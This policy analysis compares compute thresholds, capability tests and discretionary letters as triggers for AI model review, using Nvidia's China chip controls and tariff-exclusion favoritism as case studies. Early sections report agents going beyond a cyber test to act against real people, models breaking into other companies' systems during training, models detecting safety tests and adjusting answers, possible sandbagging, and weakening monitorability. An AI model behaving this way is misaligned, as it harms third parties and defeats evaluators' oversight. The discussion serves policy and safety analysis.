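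Tests for dangerous capabilities can be hard to run. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their assigned task during a cyber test and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing only around the end of September. If the law had required developers to pass such a test, they would have had to wait during the pause, but they could still have counted training operations as usual.

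### Models that suspect a test

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently because it detects the test. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested and may then fit their answers to what evaluators seem to expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Monitoring a model while people use it could partly make up for an unreliable test, but monitoring is also getting harder. AISI's tests of unreleased models indicate that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

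A model's awareness of being tested can make a good result ambiguous. 机器之心 reports Anthropic's misbehavior scores for four recent Claude models, where lower is better. Fable 5.2 had the best score, 2.67, compared with 3.19 for the much smaller Haiku 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being in a test, so its score may reflect better behavior in general or only better behavior when it recognizes a test.

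The problem is less serious for tests of capability than for tests of behavior. A model that breaks into a hardened network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it identified the task as a possible test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have deliberately underperformed. The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic concerns behavior and doesn't show that any of these models deliberately underperformed at hacking. Still, a regulator should trust a pass on a capability test more than a failure.

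This matters most for a rule that lets developers skip review after a low score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, warned that policies that tie commitments to capabilities depend on accurate evaluations, and that the field was not on track to provide them. AISI's test networks have since improved, but so have the models. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used that test, so the institute will need a harder one to measure the next advance.

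### The case for an imperfect threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. A threshold can still be useful if officials use it only to choose which developers to look at, and rely on later tests to judge whether a model is dangerous. Developers can count operations during training at almost no cost, long before there is a finished model to test.

California uses its threshold in roughly this way. The developer of a model that crosses 10^26 mainly has to publish information and report incidents, and doesn't need the state's permission. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the aim as building evidence for future regulation. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork. The same mistake would be much more serious if crossing the threshold meant a month's delay, so a threshold that is accurate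 enough for disclosure may be too crude for pre-release review.

Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, because officials may learn nothing about it until something goes wrong. The California Legislature acknowledged this risk in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed the question of which companies to include as one of the main choices facing the state.

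A lower threshold would catch more models, including more harmless ones, and a capability test could then separate those from the dangerous ones. The US government's own classified hacking test could serve that purpose, but officials would also need comparable tests for biology and other dangers. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a government benchmark for dangerous abilities is a sounder basis for reviewing models than Biden's order was.

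Lawmakers can also update a threshold, though perhaps not quickly enough. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to advise on refining the law's scope as technology advances, according to a California Legislature bill analysis, but the department cannot change the threshold itself. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. California's threshold had been in force for less than a year when Anthropic revealed that most of its new models were below it.

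## Which trigger is easier to evade?

A company that can redesign its product will find a published limit easier to evade than a letter, because it knows exactly how far it may go. Officials can use a letter to stop the redesigned product, but they first have to notice the product and decide to act. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earned at least $12 billion from one redesigned chip before officials sent a letter.

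Nvidia's sales to China are the best available test because the US government used both triggers to restrict them. It restricted the company's chips by letter in August 2022, published limits that October, tightened those limits in 2023 and sent another letter in April 2025. AI developers could get around a review in comparable ways, though there is little public evidence that any has tried.

### The letter of August 2022

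In late August 2022, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a license to send two data-center chips, the A100 and the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia. Companies use these chips to train and run AI models. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) identified the notice as an is-informed letter under section 744.21, the military-use rule, and noted that BIS rarely sent such letters. According to Fortune (2022), Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, and its competitor AMD announced restrictions of its own the same evening.

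The letter also covered chips that Nvidia had not yet designed. As Converge Digest reported, any future Nvidia chip would need a license if it roughly matched the A100 both in peak performance and in how fast it exchanged data with other chips. So Nvidia had a threshold to design around before BIS had published one. A letter can therefore set a fixed criterion that only its recipient has to follow.

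### The limits of October 2022

On October 7, BIS announced similar limits for every exporter. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2022), set two tests, and a chip bound for China needed a license under it only if it met both. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It also had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power that BIS later named total processing performance:

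total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length puts speeds at different bit lengths on the same scale. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits.

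Nvidia's specifications give the A100 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its score is

312 × 16 = 4,992.

That is 4 percent above the limit. The A100 also exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it barely met both tests.

Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's computing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering the data rate and leaving the score of 4,992 unchanged. The company said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, according to Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*. This mattered because the rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later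 made a similar version of the H100, the H800.

Nvidia also told Reuters that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. If it meant the calendar quarter, which ended in September, production began before BIS published its limits, and Nvidia must have designed the chip around the letter. If it meant its own financial quarter, which ended in October, it is less clear whether production began before the limits were published. Either way, Nvidia already had the information it needed from the letter, since lowering just one of the two measures would satisfy the letter as well.

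It is harder to say how much Chinese customers lost. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that the A800 looked like a repackaged A100, but that its slower connection was a clear downgrade for a data center that uses thousands of chips together. A year later, BIS said it had learned that some chips outside its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted. If BIS was right, the 2022 limits had more effect on which chip Nvidia sold than on what its customers could do with it.

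### The tighter limits of October 2023

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection-speed test. Under the new rule, a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a license, so the A800 needed one too. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for gaming computers, so BIS closed the gap partly by restricting a consumer product.

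BIS also wanted to stop customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose a company split the A100's design into two chips, each with half the computing power. Each would score only 2,496, but a customer could buy twice as many. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is the chip's score divided by its area in square millimeters. The A100 has an area of about 826 square millimeters, so its density is

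4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.0.

If a chip were split into two equal chips, each would have half the score and half the area, so its density would still be 6.0. The new rule required a license for data-center chips that scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92, so it would have covered both halves.

A published rule usually gives companies some warning, which customers can use to stock up. BIS rejected requests for longer delays, arguing that six months' notice of the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The 2023 rule was due to take effect on November 17, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the controls on its most powerful data-center chips applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

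That notice shortened Nvidia's selling period by 25 days. It's probably the most convincing use of discretion in the sequence, because officials used it to bring forward a restriction that was already public. It did not address what Nvidia could design next.

### The H20 and the letter of April 2025

By February 2024, Nvidia was shipping new products to China that did not need a license. Fortune (2024) reported that the U.S. government had not licensed any of the company's restricted chips, and that China's share of its data-center revenue had fallen from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage. The tighter limits had therefore cost Nvidia a lot of business, at least for a while.

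Its main replacement was the H20, which performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

148 × 16 = 2,368.

The 2023 rule had a lower tier of controls for less powerful data-center chips. It covered chips with a score of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if their density was 3.2 or more. An exporter could sell these chips to China without a license if it notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days. The H20's score was 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 2.9, so the 1,600 threshold did not apply either. Nvidia could therefore sell the chip without a license and without notifying BIS.

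The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's computing power, so the limits forced a large reduction on the measure BIS had chosen. But BIS had stopped measuring how fast a chip communicates. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report, described the H20 as slower at computing but fast at connecting to memory and to other chips. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory to generate each piece of an answer, so a chip with fast memory can run models very well even if it is poor at training them.

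The H20 brought in about $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and another $4.6 billion in early 2025 before the government intervened.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Five days later, the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to an Nvidia filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its connections to other chips) or a combination of the two. The published limits used neither measure. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 chip.

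Nvidia first estimated that the order would cost it $5.5 billion, mostly for chips it had already made and supplies it had promised to buy. It then recorded a charge of $4.5 billion and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). The company had good reason to complain, because it had explicitly designed the H20 line to comply with the earlier restrictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025). The government granted licenses for some sales in August 2025.

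### Redesign, rerouting and smuggling

Nvidia broke no rule by selling the A800 or the H20, because it built both to stay below a limit the government had published. Some people would call this compliance, not evasion. Whether it defeats the purpose of the rule depends on how well the limit measures the danger. If computing power were all that mattered, the H20 would count as a success for the 2023 rule.

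Chinese companies also obtained computing power without redesigned chips. In the 2023 rule, BIS cited credible public reports that they were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. BIS responded by requiring licenses for exports to many more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Buying through a foreign subsidiary before that change might have been legal, because the 2022 limits depended mainly on where the chip was going.

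Smuggling is different because the people involved break the law and hide it. A smuggler who sends H100s to Shenzhen with false papers needs a license under either a published limit or a letter, and does not intend to apply for one. To catch smugglers, officials need inspectors, shipping data and alert exporters. BIS added five red flags to the 2023 rule to help exporters spot smuggling.

A buyer can also acquire a chip legally and then use it illegally. Since 2022, US rules have restricted the use of American chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wanted the government to restrict the H20, argued in April 2025 that the Chinese technology company Tencent had very likely broken this rule by installing H20s in a facility that trained a large model, and that the AI developer DeepSeek had probably broken it too. These allegations came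 from an advocate, but they fit the reason the government gave Nvidia for the April letter, the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Requiring a license for every H20 is easier than finding out what each buyer does with them.

### How the triggers compare on chips

| Government action | What needed a license | Nvidia's next product for China | Time until the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
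| Letter, August 2022 | The A100, the H100 and future Nvidia chips that roughly matched the A100 on both measures | A800 | About 6 weeks |
| Published limits, October 2022 | Chips with a score of 4,800 and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second | A800 and H800 | About 12 months |
| Published limits, October 2023 | Chips with a score of 4,800, and some less powerful but dense ones | H20 | Almost 18 months |
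| Letter, April 2025 | The H20 and other Nvidia chips that matched its memory or connection speed | – | – |

The published limits clearly showed Nvidia where to stop. The H20 came within 1.3 percent of the new limit, which is hard to explain as a coincidence. Nvidia also twice exploited BIS's choice of measurements. In 2022 it reduced its chips' connection speed and kept their computing power, and after 2023 it did the reverse.

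BIS could probably have delayed this by testing more things at once, but every additional test adds complexity and can catch products that don't matter. One commenter had complained that the 2022 rule was already too complicated for anyone but a small group of experts to fully understand. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations.

The April 2025 letter shows how officials can respond to a redesigned chip. They named the H20 and covered its most likely successors by setting limits on memory speed and connection speed, the two measures on which the H20 was strongest. They did not have to write a general definition that would work for every chip maker. But Nvidia could still avoid the letter by designing a chip with slower memory and slower connections.

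Officials had to contact each company separately, because a letter binds only its recipient. That was manageable for data-center chips, where two American companies mattered most. It would have been much harder in a market with fifty suppliers, where a customer could have switched to a supplier that had not yet received a letter.

The letters' biggest weakness was timing. Officials can issue a letter in a day, yet the H20 letter came almost 18 months after the limits that Nvidia had designed the chip to meet. BIS took less time, about a year, to replace its 2022 limits with a new published rule. In this case, at least, the time needed to write a rule was not the main cause of delay.

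Officials must also have known about the chips. Reuters reported on the A800 within about a month of the 2022 rule, and the H20 was a major product of one of the world's most valuable companies. Officials had to decide whether they objected, and the signals were mixed until the end. Days before Nvidia disclosed the letter, press reports claimed the administration had decided not to restrict the H20, according to Data Center Dynamics.

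A letter may still discourage the next redesign. After losing $4.5 billion on a chip that met every published limit, Nvidia had good reason to ask officials before building another one for China. Supporters of discretion can fairly count this as a benefit, because a company that cannot rely on the published limit is less likely to design a product just below it. But the same uncertainty discourages products that officials would have allowed.

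### Ways around a review of AI models

An AI developer has more options for evasion than a chip maker because it can decide how to train a model, who may use it and whether to release it. The table shows which trigger would work better against six evasion routes that might worry critics of AI oversight.

| Route | Trigger that copes better | Observed or feared? |
|---|---|---|
| Training below a compute threshold | Discretionary | Leading models below the threshold are common, but deliberate avoidance is only feared |
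| Using a model internally without releasing it | Fixed, if it applies during training | Harm before release has occurred, but avoidance is only feared |
| Releasing first abroad | Discretionary, especially if the weights leave the country | Feared |
| Splitting a release into small updates | Fixed, if it counts all the updates together | Frequent updates are common, but avoidance is only feared |
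| Declining a voluntary review | Discretionary | Feared |
| Publishing the weights | Fixed, if it applies before publication | The exemption is reported, but its use to avoid review is only feared |

#### Training below a compute threshold

A developer could avoid a threshold of 10^26 operations by ending training just before reaching it, as Nvidia kept the H20 just below the threshold of 2,400. The developer might sacrifice less performance than Nvidia did. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 at training, while some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier using fewer than 10^26 operations. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to avoid regulation, and the lower threshold it has proposed would cover more of its own models.

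Officials could send a letter about a model of any size, as long as export law covered it. They could also set a fixed threshold and keep it secret, as the government does with its classified hacking test. A developer can't aim just below a threshold it doesn't know, although one that submits many models might eventually estimate it. The EU publishes its threshold, but the European Commission can also designate models below it.

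#### Using a model without releasing it

Pre-release review starts only when a developer plans to release a model. A developer that uses its best model only for its own research and programming does not trigger it, however capable the model is.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged last summer that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A review just before release would come too late to prevent such incidents. The incidents do not show that either company delayed a release to avoid review, and both have strong commercial reasons to sell their best models.

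A letter is a poor tool for controlling models that a company uses only internally. Officials may not know that such a model exists, whereas Chinese stores advertised the A800 chip on their websites. Even if officials did know, export law could at most restrict foreign employees' use of the model and its transfer abroad, not its use by American employees in the United States. A domestic law with a compute threshold could require the developer to report the model once training passed that threshold, even if the company never planned to sell it.

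#### Releasing first abroad

If a review applied only to American releases, a company might launch a model in another country, such as Japan, before offering it to Americans. Executive Order 14409 does not clearly create this incentive, because its process gives the government access before any outside partner gets it. No developer appears to have launched abroad to escape a review.

A letter has an advantage here because officials would hear about a public launch almost immediately and because export law exists to control what leaves the country. Commerce would have a fairly strong case for requiring a license if the developer sent the weights to a Japanese data center. But if the weights stayed on an American server and only the answers went to Japan, Commerce would face the same legal doubts as in June. If the letter arrived after the weights had left the country, Commerce could not use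 it to get them back.

A fixed criterion could also cover models launched abroad if lawmakers tied it to the developer or the training, regardless of where the launch took place. A rule that covered only models "offered in the United States" would encourage developers to launch elsewhere to avoid review.

#### Splitting a release into small updates

Developers already release new versions every few months, sometimes with only a small change in the version number. A reviewer who looked only at major new models could miss large improvements. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the UK's Zero Energy test in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took, though it is numbered as a minor revision. Companies have ordinary reasons to update often, and there is no public sign that any of them has split up a release to stay below a threshold.

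BIS dealt with a similar problem when it stopped customers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. A law on AI could likewise add up all the computation that went into a model, including later updates. To catch gains that take little training, a regulator could repeat a capability test at fixed intervals and compare the results with those of the last version it reviewed.

An official with discretion could decide that five small updates amounted to a new model, but the government would have to follow every update from every developer and keep a record of what each model could do a year earlier. Under a cumulative count, developers would do that tracking themselves.

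#### Declining the review

A developer can refuse a voluntary review. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that industry executives consider this risky, particularly if someone raises safety concerns after the release. The June letter may explain their view, since the executive order sets no penalty for refusing.

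A less confrontational way to avoid review is to conclude that it doesn't apply. According to Ramkumar, the August 2026 framework covers closed US models with "state-of-the-art" abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. People familiar with the framework said that companies and the White House could interpret this phrase differently. They expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. A company with a borderline model could therefore honestly decide that the framework didn't cover it.

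Vague wording makes a letter harder to evade, because officials interpret "unacceptable risk" and a company can't rely on a convenient reading. In a voluntary process, the company makes the first decision about whether to take part, so a vague term makes it easier to stay out.

Letters have an advantage now mostly because they are binding. If Congress made review mandatory above a clear threshold, a developer could not decline it, and the government wouldn't need to threaten an export order to make the process work.

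#### Publishing the weights

The framework reportedly leaves out models whose developers let anyone download the weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy. The Wall Street Journal reported the same exemption for open models made by US companies, such as Nvidia. The White House has not released the framework, so outsiders cannot check how it defines an open model, or whether a company could claim the exemption for a model whose weights it planned to publish later.

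The exemption has a reasonable basis. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the advanced capabilities of the best closed American models when the framework was finished. If that gap persists, officials will usually have tested similar capabilities in a closed model before an open model has them. An American review would also do little about open models from China, and a delay might push more users toward them.

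Publishing weights is the only kind of release a developer cannot undo. Anthropic was able to turn off Fable 5 in an evening because every copy was on computers it controlled or could cut off. A company that has published its weights can't recall the copies, and users can remove many of the safeguards. If an open model reached the level of capability that worries officials, they would want to examine it before publication even more than they would a closed one.

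Xinhua, citing American press reports, says that exempt models may face review later if their abilities improve sharply. As with the H20, officials would have to notice the improvement and act in time, but they might have only until the upload finished. A letter sent afterward would probably fail in practice, and also in law because the EAR exclude published software.

California's compute threshold makes no exception for open weights, so a large developer has to publish its safety information whether or not it releases the weights. A capability threshold could also cover open models by requiring a test before the weights go online. The cost would fall partly on small developers and academic groups, who might not be able to afford the tests, unless the rule also exempted them with a compute threshold.

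No developer appears to have published its weights to avoid the American review. For a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, that would mean giving away its main product to save a few weeks. The exemption is more likely to matter for companies such as Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips and benefits when more people run AI models, whoever built them.

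## Does discretion favor some companies over others?

Officials who decide case by case can favor some companies over others, and they did so in the best-measured American example. Between 2018 and 2020, the US government ruled on more than 50,000 requests for relief from tariffs on Chinese goods, and companies that lobbied won more often. Researchers disagree about whether donating to the president's party also helped. Officials have treated developers of similar AI models differently, but there is little public evidence of why.

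### Capture, favoritism and access

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the interests of the firms it governs. In the best-known account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit, because a government can do things a company cannot, such as keeping new competitors out of a market. A few firms with a lot at stake will pay to influence the rules, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not bother.

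Case-by-case review of AI would give developers many opportunities to influence officials. Developers know their own models best, so officials would depend on them for evidence and advice about each one. An official who hears mostly from developers may come to see risk as they do, and one who hopes to work for a developer later has another reason to be lenient.

In political favoritism, officials use regulation to reward supporters or punish critics. An official could review a critic's model but not a donor's, choose friendly companies as trusted partners, or attach conditions unrelated to safety. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but the D.C. Circuit panel explained the dispute differently.

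A large company can also gain an advantage because it has the money and staff to go through review. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington while officials examined GPT-5.6, which a startup with thirty employees could hardly do. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout, director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, praised the June executive order for rejecting mandatory licensing but warned that its classified tests could create a bottleneck that "only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate". So far the largest developers have borne the delays, since the August framework reportedly leaves out less capable models and open ones. Their access to officials would become an advantage once a newcomer built a model capable enough to need review.

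### What researchers found in the tariff requests

Officials have made too few decisions about AI models for anyone to measure bias statistically. Requests for tariff exclusions are a useful substitute because there were many of them and the government published each one. From July 2018, the Trump administration put tariffs on most imports from China and let companies ask it to exclude particular products. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided each request individually and denied 87 percent of them. Its officials told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that no single factor was essential. GAO found inconsistencies in how they reviewed requests, according to the California television station KEYT.

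Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, examined 7,015 exemption requests from publicly traded companies, about 13 percent of the total. Officials approved 14.6 percent of these requests. For each company, the researchers collected data on lobbying spending and donations by its political action committee during the 2016 election cycle. They chose that cycle because it came before the tariffs, so companies could not have been donating to escape them.

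The researchers then used a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to compare companies while holding constant their size, profitability, industry and type of product. They measured donations relative to a company's assets and reported the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, a typical-sized difference between companies. An increase of that size in donations to Republicans, who held the White House, raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. A one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying raised the chance by 2.15 points.

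The penalty for donating to Democrats is the most striking result. A company that lobbies may succeed because it gives officials better information, but that would not explain why one does worse after supporting the other party. Fotak and colleagues therefore interpret the pattern as reward and punishment.

Their model implies that products tied to a Chinese industrial plan were 67.3 percentage points less likely to win approval. The authors call this estimate nearly implausible and attribute it to officials almost never approving such requests. Yet their summary statistics show that these products made up 62 percent of approved requests and only 35 percent of rejected ones. The results on donations barely change when the authors leave this factor out, so the problem doesn't undo their main finding, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers. The authors also acknowledge that they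 studied one administration and could see only the political connections that companies disclosed.

Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, reached a different conclusion about politics. They analyzed all 52,746 requests and searched lobbying reports for companies that had lobbied on these particular tariffs. Lobbying raised the chance of approval by 10 to 16 points on average, but the benefit depended heavily on a company's size. Their most detailed model, which covers companies that produce goods, gives these estimates:

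| Company making the request | Effect of lobbying on the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Small | About 4 points, which could be chance |
| Large | 40 points |
| Very large | 45 points |
| Very large, with no subsidiary in China | 50 points |
| Very large, with a subsidiary in China | About zero |

Eldes and colleagues found no sign that officials favored Republican donors. They think officials gave relief to companies with many American workers to limit the damage to the American economy. But their test of donations covered only whether lobbying worked better for donors. Fotak and colleagues tested whether donations themselves were associated with approval, and used only publicly traded companies, so both results could be right.

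The geographic evidence is also inconclusive. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg, in *Section 301 and politics*, found that requests from counties with a Republican vote share 10 points higher were 10 percent more likely to be approved. Eldes and colleagues found that companies in states that had voted for Trump did slightly worse.

The size effect is the more robust finding and the one that should most worry a small AI developer. It can happen without corruption, because officials who want to protect jobs and growth will listen most closely to the companies that provide the most of both.

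### Did oversight make a difference?

The government handled requests for relief from its steel and aluminum tariffs differently. The Commerce Department posted the requests and invited objections, and an inspector general oversaw the process. When Fotak and colleagues applied their method to 14,671 of these requests, they found no link between political spending and approval, which they attribute to the stronger oversight. BIS, the agency that sends is-informed letters, also ran this process, so the result is somewhat reassuring about its staff. But officials approved about 89 percent of the requests in the sample, so they could have punished few companies by refusing them.

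The inspector general's office, however, found evidence of unofficial communications that may have given undue influence to companies objecting to tariff exclusion requests, according to Steel Market Update's *Watchdog Finds Tariff Exclusion Process May Unfairly Favor Objectors*. The objectors were largely American steelmakers, which the tariffs protected. If the concern was justified, their influence was closer to the regulatory capture Stigler described than to partisan favoritism, and a study of campaign donations would not have detected it.

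### The case for listening to companies

Lobbying can also improve case-by-case decisions. *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process* (Yan, 2025) presents a model in which companies know more than officials about the harm a tariff will cause, and lobby to communicate it. In the model, lobbying cut the economic losses from the tariffs by about 18 percent, because officials set lower tariffs and gave relief where it mattered most.

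This argument applies well to AI, since a developer knows things about its model that an official cannot easily discover. However, Yan assumes that lobbying gives officials information and cannot change their political priorities, so Yan's model doesn't test for favoritism. Only about 9 percent of the companies that asked for relief lobbied on the tariffs, so officials got their extra information from a small and probably unrepresentative group.

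The power to grant exceptions may also tempt officials to start with a broader restriction. The economists Davin Chor, Matthew Grant and Bingjing Li estimated that the government set an average tariff of 21.5 percent when it could grant exclusions and would have set 20.7 percent without them (summarized in Xie 2025, *Exclusions for Sale?*). In their model, tariffs with exclusions cost society 21 percent more than uniform tariffs would have. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic similarly began with a worldwide restriction, and a list of exempt institutions followed two weeks later. One case can't show that the exemptions encouraged the broad order, but officials would have had more reason to consider Anthropic's foreign researchers at the start if they had needed to write a single lasting rule.

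### Nvidia pays for its licenses

Chip exports provide a clearer example of officials bargaining over conditions. In April 2025, the government restricted Nvidia's H20 because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China, in return for export licenses. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a 25 percent share of the revenue.

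The legal basis for such payments is doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids fees for considering a license application. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia routed its H200 chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff on them. This gave the government a way around both bans, because officials could describe the charge as a tax on imports.

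Nvidia and the administration negotiated the percentage. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House committees that the administration had proposed 50 percent, and that he had countered with 15 and accepted 25. The committees released the transcripts on December 4, 2026. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that Huang called the demand unusual. He said Nvidia would comply if the government adopted it through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry.

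Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. An agency head may have good reasons to clear a backlog, so this pressure alone doesn't show that anyone skipped a security check.

The agreements produced much less trade than Nvidia had hoped. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. By July 2026, the US had licensed more Chinese buyers for the H200, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licenses that China granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia therefore needed both governments to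 use their discretion in its favor.

On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter, and it left such sales out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing agreement. The government's 25% share of those sales is $600 million, so it had money at stake in its own security decisions.

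The episode shows that officials can attach a price to a license and a company with access to the president can bargain over it. Officials had argued that selling China less advanced chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. That may justify issuing licenses, but it does not explain the payment, which does not stop a buyer from putting an H20 in a supercomputer. The agreements are weaker evidence that the government favored Nvidia over its rivals, because AMD accepted the same 15 percent and Trump said the H200 terms would also be open to AMD and Intel.

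Anthropic's published commitments of June 30 include no comparable payment. The company did offer the government computing power and staff for joint research, which was related to the risk. But no published rule would prevent officials from asking the next developer for something unrelated.

### One letter and several capable models

Anthropic is the only AI developer publicly known to have received an is-informed letter about its models. Just Security noted that the government's reason for singling out the company was unclear, and that some people suspected a connection to the Pentagon dispute. It suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publicly explaining what the threat was, how a company could remove it, and whether other models might face similar restrictions.

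Reasonable, nonpolitical factors could explain the difference in treatment. An administration official said no other developer's model had exceeded the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic had also left a public model online after officials asked the company to withdraw it, while OpenAI accepted their terms before releasing GPT-5.6. A regulator might fairly issue a binding order to one company and a request to the other in those circumstances.

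But these explanations imply different rules. If officials based the decision on capability, GPT-5.6 should have been a candidate for a letter two weeks later, since they reportedly considered it "Mythos-like". If they based it on cooperation, a developer could avoid a letter by agreeing to whatever they asked for, regardless of how dangerous its model was. Anthropic could not have known on June 12 which mattered more.

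In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, but this does not prove unfair treatment either, because the tests covered only one set of flaws. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly been worried about all the leading models, which does not show that officials had equally good evidence against each one.

To find out whether the government treated comparable companies alike, an outsider would need each model's results on the same tests and a record of what officials asked each developer to do. The House members requested much of this in June. An outsider would also need to know whether any other developer had received a letter, which is hard to confirm while the letters stay private.

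### Who the government's testers answer to

Fair treatment also depends on the people who run the tests. When House members asked Kessler about the evidence behind the June letter, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center, still part of the Commerce Department, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center.

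A month later, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked center staff to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, described a weak organization with no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

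The reporting line matters because Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Testers who answer to the people making such requests may feel pressure to find a danger that justifies an existing restriction, or to overlook a danger in a favored company's model. An informal arrangement is especially hard for outsiders to check because it may leave no written instructions.

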